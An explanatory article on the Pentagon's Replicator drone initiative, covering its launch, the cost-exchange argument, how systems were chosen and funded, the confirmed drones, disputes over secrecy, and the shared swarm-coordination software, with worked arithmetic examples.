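# The Replicator initiative and its software for commanding thousands of low-cost drones

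## What Replicator was and what it promised

Replicator was a United States Department of Defense initiative to equip American forces with several thousand cheap, uncrewed and partly autonomous machines within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, announced it on August 28, 2023, and the deadline was the end of August 2025. The machines were to work in several "domains", the military's word for air, land, sea and space, mainly to help deter or defeat China in the western Pacific. This first effort was later called Replicator 1. Replicator 2, which followed in September 2024, focused on defending against small drones.

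Much of the programme is still deliberately secret, so the public record consists largely of what officials chose to disclose. The fullest account of the programme's origins is *Move Fast and Scale*, a June 2026 history by Hicks and Aaron Sherman, who was her speechwriter. Both have a stake in how the programme is remembered. They explain that they wanted Beijing to know the intent and the timetable but not the details. China's state broadcaster aired a segment on the plan three days after it was announced.

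### The promise

Hicks announced Replicator in Washington, in a keynote to a conference of the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade body. The War Zone's *Replicator Is DOD's Big Play To Build Thousands Of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) reported the same day that the goal was to field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems, across several domains, in 18 to 24 months. Hicks admitted that this was "easier said than done". On September 6 she gave a second speech, in Arlington, Virginia, partly using material cut from the first for length. She and Sherman regard the two as a single launch. A year later, in a speech covered in Air University's *Defense Community Increasing Pace of Innovation, Hicks Says*, Hicks repeated the goal and gave the deadline as the end of August 2025.

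"Multiple thousands" could mean 2,000 machines or 9,000, and Hicks named no models because the department had not yet picked any. She and Sherman compare the method to a moonshot, in which the goal and the date come first. But promising to field the systems set a demanding standard. A system is on contract once the military has ordered it and delivered once the maker has handed it over, but it is fielded only when a trained unit has it and can use it. Each stage can come months after the previous one.

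In her September speech, reported in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), Hicks asked the audience to imagine floating, solar-powered pods of sensors, ground vehicles that carry supplies or scout ahead of troops, satellites launched "scores at a time", and flocks of aircraft flying at every altitude. These were illustrations, and the systems that officials have since confirmed, or that reporters have identified, include aerial drones, uncrewed boats and an undersea vehicle, but no ground vehicles or satellites. Hicks also said that Replicator would not be a "program of record", meaning a procurement with its own standing place in the budget, and that the department would not request new money for it in fiscal 2024.

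*Innovation Strategy to Counter China's Military Buildup* (Clark, 2023), a story from the Pentagon's news service, defines the "attritable" platforms Replicator promised as uncrewed ones built cheaply enough that commanders can "tolerate a higher degree of risk in employing them". An attritable machine can be reusable. A reconnaissance drone that returns from fifty flights is still attritable if its commander can accept losing it on the next. A loitering munition, by contrast, is single-use because it waits over an area and then destroys itself by striking a target.

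The term "attritable" came with no price ceiling, and people inside the Pentagon disagreed about it. According to Hicks and Sherman, one of the armed services used the first meeting of the programme's steering group to ask for a definition that would not conflict with its other modernization plans. The Air Force had already begun to prefer "affordable mass", because "attritable" suggested more readiness to lose the aircraft than commanders might feel.

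"Autonomous" is a matter of degree. An autonomous machine does some part of its job without a person steering it, such as holding a course, avoiding an obstacle, searching an area or recognising a vehicle. It does not necessarily pick its own targets, which the Pentagon regulates under a separate rule, Directive 3000.09. Officials combined the terms in the label ADA2, for "all-domain attritable autonomous" systems. The label is also a pun on A2/AD, or "anti-access/area denial", the military's shorthand for the missiles and sensors with which China could keep American forces at a distance.

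### Why many cheap machines

The military argument for Replicator begins with China's mass, which Hicks called the country's biggest advantage: "More ships. More missiles. More people." In the Brookings Institution's panel transcript *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), David Berger, who led the US Marine Corps until 2023, said he had concluded by about 2019 that China could out-produce the United States and that better technology would no longer make up the difference.

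American buying habits had made the problem worse. In testimony to a House subcommittee, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) as *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change* (2023), CNAS analyst Paul Scharre said that for decades each new ship and aircraft had cost more than the last, so the military could afford fewer of them. The machines in such a force are individually capable, but there are few to lose. Hicks proposed spreading some of the fighting power over many inexpensive machines, which would give an enemy more to find and hit, rather than matching China ship for ship. The carriers and bombers would stay in service.

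The evidence that such a force could work came from Ukraine. CNAS cites an estimate by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research body, that Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month in 2023. It could sustain those losses because commercial replacements were cheap and easy to get. Scharre noted that drones watched the battlefield so closely that both armies found it hard to gather troops for a surprise attack, though drones had not replaced infantry or artillery.

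How far this carries over to the Pacific is disputed, even among people who favour drones. Ukraine is fighting one war for survival on its own land, and Berger called that situation "a subset" of what American forces must prepare for. The moderator of the Brookings Institution panel recalled that Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the Pacific, had warned against treating short-range drones as the answer to everything in a theatre 8,000 miles across, though Paparo had also spoken of turning the Taiwan Strait into a "hellscape" of drones if China invaded. T.S. Allen, an Army officer who directed Replicator 1, said Ukraine had shown that masses of drones can deny an enemy the use of air, land or sea, but that the American services mostly see their task as winning superiority there. He did not think anyone had yet proved that denial matters more. Ukraine's experience is good evidence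 that an army can lose cheap drones by the thousand and replace them, but much weaker evidence about distance and weather. *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), a briefing by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, lists both among the open questions about the chosen systems.

The last part of the argument is about cost exchange, which compares what one side spends on an attack with what the other spends to stop it. This comparison favours cheap drones when they can only be shot down with something more expensive. Scharre gave the example of the Russian Orlan-10 reconnaissance drone, which cost around $100,000. Ukrainian troops often let it fly because shooting it down would have used up a scarce surface-to-air missile.

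A small calculation shows the mechanism; all its figures are assumed. An attacker sends 100 drones that cost $50,000 each, or $5 million in total. The defender fires one interceptor missile at each drone, and a missile costs $1 million, so the defence costs $100 million:

(100 × $1,000,000) ÷ (100 × $50,000) = 20

Even if every missile hits, the defender spends twenty dollars for each dollar the attacker spends. Supply also matters, because 40 drones get through if the defender has only 60 missiles.

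The result depends heavily on the two prices. At $200,000 a drone, the ratio drops from 20 to 5. That is a realistic worry. Aditi Kumar, a former deputy head of the office that ran Replicator, told a Brookings Institution audience that American industry was still some way from the $10,000 to $50,000 the Pentagon wanted to pay for one class of drone, which she contrasted with $150,000 to $200,000. If the defender can instead use a gun or a small interceptor at $5,000 a shot, the ratio falls to 0.1 and the attacker is wasting money. The ratio also leaves out the value of the drone's target. A $1 million missile that saves a warship is well worth its price. The cost exchange is therefore a reason to buy cheap drones only as long as the enemy's defences stay expensive, which is not guaranteed. American forces faced the same problem as defenders when Houthi fighters in Yemen launched drones at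 Navy ships in the Red Sea, one of the threats behind Replicator 2.

### A thousand drones and a swarm

Large numbers of drones are difficult to direct. The Congressional Research Service defines swarming as cooperative behaviour in which uncrewed systems "autonomously coordinate with one another to accomplish a mission", so a thousand drones flown by a thousand pilots are not a swarm. If ten drones in a swarm are searching a stretch of sea and an enemy shoots one down, the other nine divide its sector among themselves. Without that ability, a person has to notice the gap and send another drone. Software that lets uncrewed machines share out tasks and adjust to one another in this way is called collaborative autonomy.

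Hicks set a goal for the number of machines but no standard for how they would coordinate. In her August speech, she said the systems should keep working as a distributed group when an enemy jams or cuts their communications, but she set no target or test for this. The Congressional Research Service describes swarming as a possible result of Replicator that would probably need further advances in artificial intelligence or networking. On the first day, journalists at The War Zone expected the networks connecting the machines to be the hardest part, and collaboration among different types of machines to matter most.

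People inside the programme took longer to realise this. When Hicks promised multiple thousands of machines, Kumar recalled, "we all went to hardware". Kumar came to think that thousands of machines alone were "not that helpful" to a commander who had to orchestrate them, and wished that the software had come up sooner. She also said that the technology becomes markedly more complex beyond around 30 machines. The department later began two software projects, ACT for coordination and ORIENT for communications. Assessing Replicator's first aim therefore requires measuring both how many machines reached the troops and how many could act together, and a good result on the first would be little evidence of a good result on the second.

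### The other thing to be replicated

Hicks said in September 2023 that the "replication" in the programme's name "isn't just about production". The department also wanted to reuse its method for reaching the goal "again and again" for other equipment. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023) presents Replicator as a process for the whole department, with attritable drones as its first iteration.

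The second aim was a response to how slowly the Pentagon bought weapons. Scharre cited an average of 11 years from the start of a major American weapons programme to its first usable capability. Pentagon officials call the gap between a working prototype and mass production the "valley of death", because promising equipment runs out of money or sponsors there. Earlier leaders had pushed individual projects through. Defense Secretary Robert Gates rushed mine-resistant trucks to Iraq and Afghanistan, where casualties among troops in them were about 75 per cent lower than in Humvees. But Hicks and Sherman point out that the trucks were an exception and ordinary buying went on much as before. They wanted a procedure that would outlast the officials who started it.

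Replicator's charter, which Hicks signed on the day of the announcement, directed a steering group of senior officials to focus on one military gap at a time, for 18 months. A gap qualified if it was a key problem shared by the services, work on it was moving too slowly, forces needed a solution within a single five-year planning cycle, and commercial technology might speed up the work. The charter mentioned neither drones nor the name Replicator. Hicks withheld both until the speech so that nobody in the Pentagon could weaken the plan beforehand.

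The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, coordinated the work, while the armed services led most of the buying. Replicator 1 had two rounds of selection, called tranches. Hicks approved tranche 1.1 in December 2023 and tranche 1.2, which put more emphasis on software, in the summer of 2024. Replicator 2 was the first attempt to repeat the procedure. This time the steering group vetted several problems before Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin chose to focus on protecting important bases and troop concentrations from small drones.

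Because Replicator had two aims, people could call it a success on either. Allen told a Brookings Institution audience in August 2025 that hundreds of drones had reached the troops by the time he left, a couple of months earlier, and that thousands more were on contract, which he counted as "sort of mission accomplished". Hicks and Sherman say they do not know whether the department met the numerical goal on time, and they rest much of their case on changed habits and the money Congress has since given to similar weapons. That is a fair reading of what Hicks set out to do in 2023, since she announced both aims at the launch. It is also convenient, because a change in how the department buys things has no deadline, unlike the numerical goal, which anyone with access to the figures can check. In *Is Replicator Replicable?*, a September 2025 Belfer Center study, Richard Haley, Michael Harteveldt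 and Ethan Kessler examined the second aim separately. They accepted DIU's report that deliveries were on track, but still found it an open question whether the department could sustain and repeat the process behind those deliveries.

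## How the drones were chosen, paid for and bought

The Pentagon normally decides what it needs, budgets for it, and then buys it. Replicator's managers did much of this at once and some of it in reverse. They began with a promise of thousands of drones, looked for existing products, and later matched them to needs the military had approved on other occasions.

The ordinary buying process, as the Belfer Center study describes it, starts when a regional command reports something its forces cannot do. The Joint Staff, which serves the country's most senior officers, analyses the gap and validates a formal requirement. This could take two years under the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, which the Pentagon began to replace in August 2025. The department then plans a budget, usually before anyone has tested the technology, and an office in one of the armed services writes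 specifications and hires a contractor. Each extra specification can mean a redesign and more tests. The officers in charge have little reason to hurry, because a mistake hurts their careers more than speed helps them.

### Who proposed and who chose

Replicator started from a list of equipment that Indo-Pacific Command, which directs American forces in the region, had asked DIU to speed up. Attritable autonomous systems were at the top. The armed services then nominated machines, many from programmes they were already running. Doug Bush, the Army's head of acquisition, told C4ISRNet (2023) that his service had put forward larger aerial drones. The commands for the Middle East and Latin America offered systems they had already tried out.

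Two committees reviewed the nominations. The Defense Innovation Working Group met monthly under DIU's director, Doug Beck. It checked whether each machine would help Indo-Pacific Command, whether it worked as promised and whether its maker could produce it in quantity. It sent its favourites to the steering group that Hicks had chartered, which met every three months under Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Hicks made the final decision. The steering group had nearly the same members as the council that validates military requirements, so the officials best placed to delay Replicator were already involved in its decisions.

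The group first met a month after the launch, and Hicks approved the first systems in December 2023. Hicks and Sherman write that staff met this schedule by working in parallel on steps that are normally done in sequence. A regional command, the Joint Staff and a service would confirm a need together on one secure call instead of sending a memo from office to office. Meanwhile, other staff estimated how many machines a factory could make and at what price, and searched for existing contracts the Pentagon could use.

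The Belfer Center researchers, who interviewed 29 people, report that Hicks announced Replicator without a formal requirement. DIU later asked the Joint Staff to find requirements it had already validated that fitted the programme, chiefly because funding depended on having them. The researchers, one of whom had worked for DIU's deputy director, call this common practice and see "negligible downside risk" in it for commercial products. That is a reasonable view of small drones, which can change before a two-year review is finished. But a broadly worded requirement found afterwards shows only that a drone is useful, not that it was the best thing to buy for a war over Taiwan.

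To enter tranche 1.1, a system had to meet a commander's stated need, be technically mature or nearly so, and have a route to mass production. These criteria favoured products already on sale, such as the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition that dated from 2020. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the Army had submitted it. Janes noted that for tranche 1.2 the Pentagon took aerial systems from competitions it was already running. Two of these systems were on DIU's list of drones cleared for military use.

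The services had ranked such projects well below ships and fighter jets. One former official told the Belfer Center researchers that Replicator "turned those autonomy orphans into winners". The programme moved quickly largely because it chose from existing projects. That also makes Replicator's contribution hard to measure, since the services would presumably have bought some of these machines anyway.

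### Who did the buying

The services ran most of the purchases through their own acquisition offices. DIU, which Hicks called the "engine room", found out what was holding a purchase up and got the responsible officials to settle it. Hicks and Sherman divided the work this way partly because the Senate committee that controls defence spending wanted the services in charge, and partly to change the services' habits.

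DIU also held competitions, using a procedure called a Commercial Solutions Opening. DIU publishes a short description of a military problem rather than a detailed specification, and companies have about ten days to respond with up to five pages of text or fifteen slides. It invites the best to pitch in person, then picks winners and negotiates contracts. The negotiations were meant to take two or three months, but the average had risen above six months in fiscal 2023 because DIU had more competitions than it expected.

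The contracts used "other transaction" authority, a legal power that lets an agency pay for research, prototypes and production outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook. This lets a small company sell to the Pentagon without setting up the special accounting that the rulebook requires. But many of the rulebook's standard terms don't apply either, so officials have to negotiate matters such as patent ownership separately for each contract. The Pentagon has few people who are good at this, and losing bidders can also sue.

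The schedule was tight even on this faster route, as the competition for uncrewed boats shows. DIU opened it on January 30, 2024, under the name Production-Ready, Inexpensive, Maritime Expeditionary (PRIME), and more than 100 companies applied. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Hicks Announces First Tranche of Replicator Capabilities* (2024) gives summer 2024 as the date for the first awards, which left the winners about a year to build, test and deliver the boats.

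In August 2024, *Pentagon begins awarding contracts for next round of Replicator* (Albon, 2024) reported that the Pentagon had signed contracts for only part of the second tranche. By November, the department had considered more than 500 firms and given contracts to over 30, three-quarters of them from outside the traditional defence industry, according to *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2024). These figures, which include software companies, are decent evidence that Replicator reached new suppliers, but they do not show how many machines the department ordered.

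### Why the Pentagon had to move money

Congress grants defence money in separate budget lines, each for a stated purpose. Moving some of it to another purpose later is called reprogramming. The Pentagon can move small sums on its own authority, but for procurement in fiscal 2024 it needed approval from the leaders of four congressional committees to move more than $15 million or 20 per cent of the budget line, whichever was lower. The limit for a $40 million line was therefore $8 million.

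Replicator relied on reprogramming because the Pentagon had sent Congress its fiscal 2024 budget before Hicks settled on drones. Money requested in the next budget could not arrive before October 2024, when more than half of Replicator's two years would be gone. Senate appropriators had also written in July 2023 that they would not give the department blanket authority to start new programmes between budgets, and complained that it did not fully use its existing reprogramming powers.

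The Belfer Center study found that the services resisted Replicator most once they learned they would be funding much of it. Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on military technology, warned against taking money from the budget for long-range anti-ship missiles to pay for it. Hicks assured Gallagher that this would not happen, and the department looked instead for programmes that were spending too slowly to use all their money.

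The Congressional Research Service lists a $300 million reprogramming request for fiscal 2023 and an additional $200 million in fiscal 2024 appropriations. Adding them to get $500 million is a mistake because, according to Hicks and Sherman, Senate appropriators cancelled the funding lines named as sources in the request and put that money into the fiscal 2024 defence bill. The bill's explanatory statement acknowledged only "more than $200,000,000", a deliberately low figure, because the Pentagon and Congress wanted to hide which kinds of drone the money was for.

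The U.S. Department of Defense later said the bill provided about $300 million, which supported the reprogramming request. The rest of the roughly $500 million for 2024 came from other sources within the department. The request and the appropriation were therefore largely the same money. Shortly before the bill passed, Defense News (2024) quoted Hicks describing them in similar terms: "We need one of those two pathways to move forward."

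The second $500 million was harder to secure. Officials were already counting it in August 2024, when Albon reported that the Pentagon had secured nearly $1 billion over two years, but they had only requested it. Congress then extended the previous year's funding instead of passing a regular defence budget for fiscal 2025. In July 2025 it included $500 million for attritable autonomous systems in a separate spending law, and Hicks and Sherman interpret this money as filling the gap. If so, Replicator did get its $1 billion, but the second half became law only about eight weeks before the deadline. That was too late to pay for many machines that troops could have by then, unless the services had already covered the orders from other funds.

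### What a billion dollars could buy

If the whole $1 billion had gone on machines, the average price would have been:

$1,000,000,000 ÷ 2,000 machines = $500,000 each

$1,000,000,000 ÷ 3,000 machines ≈ $333,000 each

Neither of the Pentagon's two announcements gives a price for any system. Hicks told reporters in late 2023 that each machine would cost from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars and should last three to five years, according to C4ISRNet. Both averages fall towards the expensive end of that range. Kumar mentioned industry prices of up to $200,000 for one class of drone, for which the Pentagon wanted to pay no more than $50,000. With $1 billion, it could buy 5,000 of them at the higher price or 20,000 at the lower.

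A fleet of only 2,000 or 3,000 therefore implies that some machines cost far more than small drones, or that much of the money was spent on other things. Both are plausible, as two invented splits across real spending categories show. Two thousand drones at $100,000 each and a thousand larger craft at $800,000 each would cost $1 billion. Alternatively, if $400 million of the $1 billion went to software, testing and integration, the rest would buy 3,000 machines at an average of $200,000 each.

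For tranche 1.2, Hicks told the services and commands to pay for any hardware they proposed from their own budgets, with central funds reserved mainly for the shared software. DIU paid for most of the initial competitions. Some of the machines that count towards the goal may therefore have been paid for from other budgets, in which case $1 billion is not the full cost and an average based on it is too low. Nobody outside the programme can work out a real unit price without the classified quantities and contract values.

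Robertson (2025) reported in *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* that many supporters who worked on Replicator from outside the Pentagon wanted a bigger budget and more weapons on order. One was Chris Brose, an executive at the drone maker Anduril, who hoped that Hicks's successors would deliver "the real scale". Anduril stood to gain from a larger programme because its products were among the systems chosen.

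### The machines that officials named

The Pentagon named only one weapon from tranche 1.1, the Switchblade 600. It is fired from a tube, according to The War Zone, and AeroVironment's *AV's Switchblade 600 Selected for Tranche 1* (2024) describes it as a weapon that soldiers can carry and use against armoured vehicles. Flying's *DOD Confirms First Batch of Replicator Drone Deliveries* gives its flight time.

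Tranche 1.2 added four systems. Two were small scouting drones for Army companies, which are units of roughly 100 to 200 soldiers. One of these was the C-100, and the endurance figure for it in The Washington Times (2024) came from its maker. The third was a Marine Corps weapon, which Shephard Media's *Second tranche of UAVs for Replicator programme announced* (2024) identifies as the 600M version of the Altius. Four companies were still competing with prototypes for the fourth, the Enterprise Test Vehicle.

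The Congressional Research Service adds two systems, citing other reports. One of them, the DroneHunter F700, probably belongs to Replicator 2, the later counter-drone effort, because the Service's source for it is the January 2026 notice of that effort's first purchase.

| System and maker | Job | Range or endurance made public | Armed? | How firmly known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600, AeroVironment | Loitering munition for hitting armoured vehicles | Up to 40 minutes in the air | Yes | Confirmed, tranche 1.1 |
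| Uncrewed boats, several makers | Not announced | None | Not announced | Type confirmed, tranche 1.1; PRIME competition |
| Altius-600, Anduril | Marine Corps loitering munition that can launch from air, land or sea | "Beyond-line-of-sight"; no distance | Yes | Confirmed, tranche 1.2 |
| Ghost-X, Anduril | Small helicopter-style scout that finds targets | None | Announced for scouting only | Confirmed, tranche 1.2 |
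| C-100, Performance Drone Works | Scout that finds targets | Up to 74 minutes with a payload | Announced for scouting only | Confirmed, tranche 1.2 |
| Enterprise Test Vehicle, four competing makers | Aerial test bed for new components and ways of using weapons | At least 500 nautical miles required | Meant to test weapon options | Confirmed, tranche 1.2 |
| Dive-LD, Anduril | Undersea vehicle | None | Not announced | Reported |
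| DroneHunter F700, Fortem Technologies | Defence against drones | None | Not announced | Reported; probably Replicator 2 |

Officials presented all of Replicator 1's machines as autonomous, but the two announcements do not specify what each one does without an operator. This omission matters most for the loitering munitions, because it leaves unclear whether a person picks the target.

The Pentagon also kept whole categories classified. In tranche 1.1, these included other maritime systems and some defences against drones, and in tranche 1.2, low-cost long-range strike weapons and more uncrewed maritime craft. It did not publish quantities for any system.

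### Can they reach the fight?

Replicator was meant to deter China, but the drones on the public list look better suited to a land war. Analysts and former officials told C4ISRNet in 2023 that small drones would be hard to use in defending Taiwan, because American forces would have to travel hundreds of miles to reach the island. Some analysts had suggested storing the drones on Taiwan beforehand.

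The endurance figures support the critics. To cover 300 miles in its 74 minutes of flight, a C-100 would have to average more than 240 miles an hour. A Switchblade 600, with 40 minutes, would have to average 450. Neither speed is realistic for a small battlefield drone, so someone has to bring these drones close to the enemy first. An aircraft or ship can release the Altius-600 nearer to the target, which solves part of the problem, but the aircraft or ship then has to survive the trip.

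The Pentagon's selection process may have favoured short-range systems. The services nominated the candidates, and the Belfer Center researchers argue that DIU reduced resistance by picking systems the services already wanted. Army leaders wanted more Switchblades after seeing them used on land in Ukraine, and in March 2024 Bush said that the first systems came mainly from the Army. In tranche 1.2 the services had to fund their own hardware, which gave them more reason to propose systems that suited them. This doesn't prove that the choices were wrong, since soldiers and marines posted on Pacific islands would also need scout drones and anti-armour weapons.

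The strongest answer to the range objection is long-range strike weapons and uncrewed boats, the obvious means of covering Pacific distances, but much of the spending on them is classified. The Enterprise Test Vehicle shows that planners took range seriously, but it was still at the prototype stage in November 2024. In July 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general began investigating matters that included whether the systems met Indo-Pacific Command's needs, and the Congressional Research Service still described the investigation as ongoing in January 2026.

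### The quarrel over secrecy

Hicks's surprise announcement left Congress and industry unsure what Replicator would involve. Several congressional aides told C4ISRNet that they had no advance notice, and a former official recalled Pentagon acquisition staff improvising talking points in the hallway after the speech. In *Outside Perspectives on the DoD's Replicator Program*, his testimony at a House hearing that October, Bryan Clark said officials had disclosed little beyond the goal of thousands of uncrewed systems in two years. Gallagher, who chaired the hearing, complained that the public still had no details but also said "I want it to work," according to the U.S. Congress transcript.

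Companies had more practical questions. One executive wanted to know how to apply, how much money was available and what technology the Pentagon wanted, and concluded: "Right now it's baseless PR spin." In December 2023, after Hicks met executives in California, several complained anonymously to Politico, whose headline called the plans "disorganized and confusing". The Naval Postgraduate School (2023) newsletter said some confusion was to be expected from a new and disruptive process. Brose publicly told the anonymous critics to help or keep quiet. He was not neutral, since the Pentagon later chose several of Anduril's products.

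Hicks argues that the Pentagon briefed people in private. She and Sherman count several dozen briefings to members of Congress and their staff, some of them classified, and point out that Gallagher said Replicator was "moving in the right direction" after attending one. There was also little to disclose in the first few months, because Hicks did not approve any systems until December. DIU had no legal power to classify information, so another Pentagon office had to write the rules on what officials could reveal, and it did not finish until spring 2024.

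That defence is more convincing for the autumn of 2023 than for the following winter. The Pentagon sent Congress its reprogramming request and a classified spending plan in February 2024, but a Senate aide told Defense News that officials didn't mention specific systems until a briefing in March. The aide wanted the Pentagon to become more open within the next six to eight months. Congress also used the 2024 defence bill to require Hicks to brief lawmakers within 60 days on what Replicator would cost through the end of the decade and how the military planned to maintain and use the systems.

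Keeping models and quantities from China is a reasonable military precaution, but it does not explain why companies could not find out how to apply or why the overall budget stayed vague for six months. Hicks and Sherman concede part of this, writing that stating the total and the funding plan earlier might have prevented some of the criticism.

The vagueness was a problem for a programme that depended on fast production. By December 2023, many drone makers had told C4ISRNet that they were expanding, but none had said Replicator was the reason, and some investors were steering their companies away from it. Rob Lehman of Saronic, which makes uncrewed boats, warned that a firm that waited for a contract before expanding would probably miss the deadline.

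## The shared software meant to make the drones work together

Makers usually sell a drone with its own control station, radio and software. This works for a unit that uses one type of drone, but Replicator bought from many makers at once, and its managers wanted one company's aircraft to work with another's boat.

Separate control stations are the most visible obstacle to making the drones work together. If one maker's scout finds an enemy vessel and another maker's loitering munition has to attack it, somebody must read the position from one screen and enter it on the other, which becomes unmanageable with two hundred drones.

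Differences in how drones report data are easier to miss. Suppose one aircraft measures its height from sea level and another from the ground beneath it. To keep them apart, a planner sends the first to 160 metres and the second to 100. This works over water, but over a hill 60 metres high, both are 160 metres above the sea and can collide. Translation software can correct for this, but it cannot connect two radios that use different frequencies. Those need new hardware, or a third machine that carries both kinds of radio.

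The work also grows quickly with the number of types. If engineers connect ten types of machine directly to one another, they have to build a link for every pair:

(10 × 9) ÷ 2 = 45 links

With a shared standard, each type needs only one adapter, so ten types need ten adapters. Adding an eleventh type would take one more adapter, instead of the ten new links needed to connect it directly to every other type.

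A shared standard helps only if everyone adopts the same one. In March 2024, a Pentagon research service, the Defense Systems Information Analysis Center (DSIAC), was still asking industry for candidate standards in a notice titled *What open architectures, standards, and communication protocols exist for collaborative and autonomous* unmanned systems. The Navy had its own standard for uncrewed vessels, the Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture. The Navy's Leviathan software follows that standard and lets one operator manage several boats, according to Defence Blog's *US Navy tests drone boat swarm*. This work was separate from Replicator's software projects, and a standard for boats does not by itself connect them to aircraft.

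### Two contests

DIU decided to buy the connecting software separately from the drones. Kumar said in Defense One's *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms* that this was difficult because the software had to fit "all manner of hardware systems", some of which might then need changes of their own. Kumar wanted "government-owned architectures", meaning the Pentagon would own the design that determines how the parts connect. A supplier could then improve or replace one part without controlling the rest.

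Work on the software started well after work on the drones. *Pentagon's Replicator effort will focus on software next* (Albon, 2024) reported that Captain Alex Campbell, who ran DIU's naval work, told a conference in February 2024 that senior leaders wanted the second tranche to include software as well. Hicks had approved the first drones two months earlier. DIU opened the ACT and ORIENT contests that July and announced the winners on November 20, in a release that U.S. Indo-Pacific Command also posted. That left little more than nine months before the deadline.

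The Autonomous Collaborative Teaming (ACT) project was for coordinating the drones. It drew 165 proposals from 132 companies, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon unveils winners of Replicator software contracts*, and DIU chose Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero. The Opportunistic, Resilient and Innovative Expeditionary Network Topology (ORIENT) project was for keeping the drones in contact. It drew 130 proposals from 119 companies, and the contracts went to Viasat, Aalyria, Higher Ground and IoT/AI. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon picks programmers to connect its Replicator drone swarms* (2024) gives a total of 251 companies, which is the sum of the two figures and so double-counts any company that entered both contests.

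All seven contracts were for prototypes. Breaking Defense's *DIU picks 7 companies to support Replicator autonomy, C2 efforts* noted that DIU disclosed neither their value nor a schedule for the work. The awards show which companies' products DIU wanted to try, but not that the Pentagon had ordered software for every drone in the programme.

DIU said a Replicator machine could be useful alone or in a swarm of its own type, but mixed teams would be the most resilient and effective. It called this "heterogeneous collaboration" and promised it for systems troops would receive within the following year. The goal for ACT was "automated coordination of swarms of hundreds or thousands of uncrewed assets" across air, land and sea.

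### What ACT's suppliers offered

According to ExecutiveGov's *DIU Solicits Tech Proposals for Autonomous Collaborative Teaming*, DIU wanted software that could manage and prioritise missions, manage communications, and combine detections from different sensors into a single track for each target. The software also needed a user interface for planning missions for hundreds of vehicles and viewing their data as it arrived. All of this had to work while an enemy was interfering with navigation and communications.

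The request for a single track addresses a common problem. Two drones that see the same boat from different sides will report slightly different positions. If the software treats these as two boats, it may send two munitions after one target. If it merges reports too readily, it may treat two boats sailing close together as one and fail to target the second.

L3Harris, a large American defence contractor, had the broadest stated role. The company says DIU selected it to provide a user interface, develop collaborative autonomy and serve as "systems integrator", the company that makes the separate parts work together. Its design accepts algorithms from other companies, and the military was already using it for experiments at the time of the announcement.

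Anduril offered Lattice for Mission Autonomy, part of the software platform it uses for its own products. Anduril says in its announcement, published by ASDNews as *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy for Replicator Systems*, that an operator can combine the sensors, controls and weapons of several machines and then give them a joint task. Its examples include searching an area, tracking and intercepting a target, relaying signals and arriving at the same moment.

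Swarm Aero, a California start-up founded in 2022 that is also developing a large uncrewed aircraft, offered software called Legion. The company says that existing practice assigns up to four people to each remotely piloted aircraft. It says Legion lets operators state a goal, which the software turns into commands for large numbers of machines.

These descriptions overlap, since each company offered a way for a few people to direct many machines. DIU said the winners would collectively provide the interfaces, autonomy software and network management. Lattice and Legion may have been meant as parts of one system, since only L3Harris describes itself as the integrator, but they may equally have been rivals for the same job.

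Ownership was also a sensitive issue because Anduril makes both Lattice and several of Replicator's drones. The company describes Lattice as open to other makers' machines and hopes it will help establish the "mission autonomy baseline" for all the armed services. An open design lets competitors connect, but its owner can still decide how it changes. Kumar wanted the Pentagon to own the connecting design. Without that ownership, the Pentagon would depend on one of its drone suppliers for the software that directs the others' drones if Lattice became the common baseline.

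### From one order to many tasks

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, a research paper from April 2023, describes software of this kind that directs more than 150 vehicles through several layers. A person translates the aims of a mission into manoeuvres for the swarm, and algorithms break these down into simple actions for each robot. According to the paper, nobody had yet deployed large swarms outside simulation.

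DIU has not published the algorithms behind ACT, so this example illustrates only the general method. A commander wants to search a stretch of sea for enemy boats within half an hour. An operator marks the stretch on a map and enters the time limit and any zones the drones must avoid. The software divides the stretch into areas small enough for one drone each to search in time. It then checks which drones have suitable sensors and enough fuel, and assigns them to the areas.

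An adapter for each type of drone then converts the assignment into a form its autopilot can use, such as a list of points to fly through. The network carries these instructions to the drones, and each autopilot flies its own route. During the search, the drones send back their positions, remaining fuel and anything their sensors detect. If a drone stops reporting, the software reassigns its area.

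The assignment step is a well-known mathematical problem. Suppose three drones, A, B and C, have to search three areas, and each drone takes one area. The travel times, in minutes, are:

| Drone | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 3 |

A simple rule is to make the cheapest pairing first, then the cheapest of those that remain. C goes to area 3, which takes three minutes, and A goes to area 1, which takes four. B has to take area 2, nine minutes away:

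3 + 4 + 9 = 16 minutes of travel

The best assignment sends A to area 2, B to area 1 and C to area 3:

5 + 5 + 3 = 13 minutes of travel

Drone A gives up its nearest area and flies one minute longer, which saves drone B four minutes. The last drone also reaches its area after five minutes instead of nine, which may matter more to a commander than the total flight time.

There are only six ways to assign three drones to three areas, one to each, so a computer can try them all. With ten drones and ten areas, there are 3,628,800. Since the 1950s, mathematicians have had methods that find the best assignment without checking every one, and a modern computer can use them for a thousand drones. The problem is harder when a table of separate travel times can't describe it. If each drone has to visit several areas, the order affects the total travel time. If two drones have to reach a target together,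 the right choice for one depends on the choice for the other. Travel times also change as the drones move, so the software has to keep recalculating.

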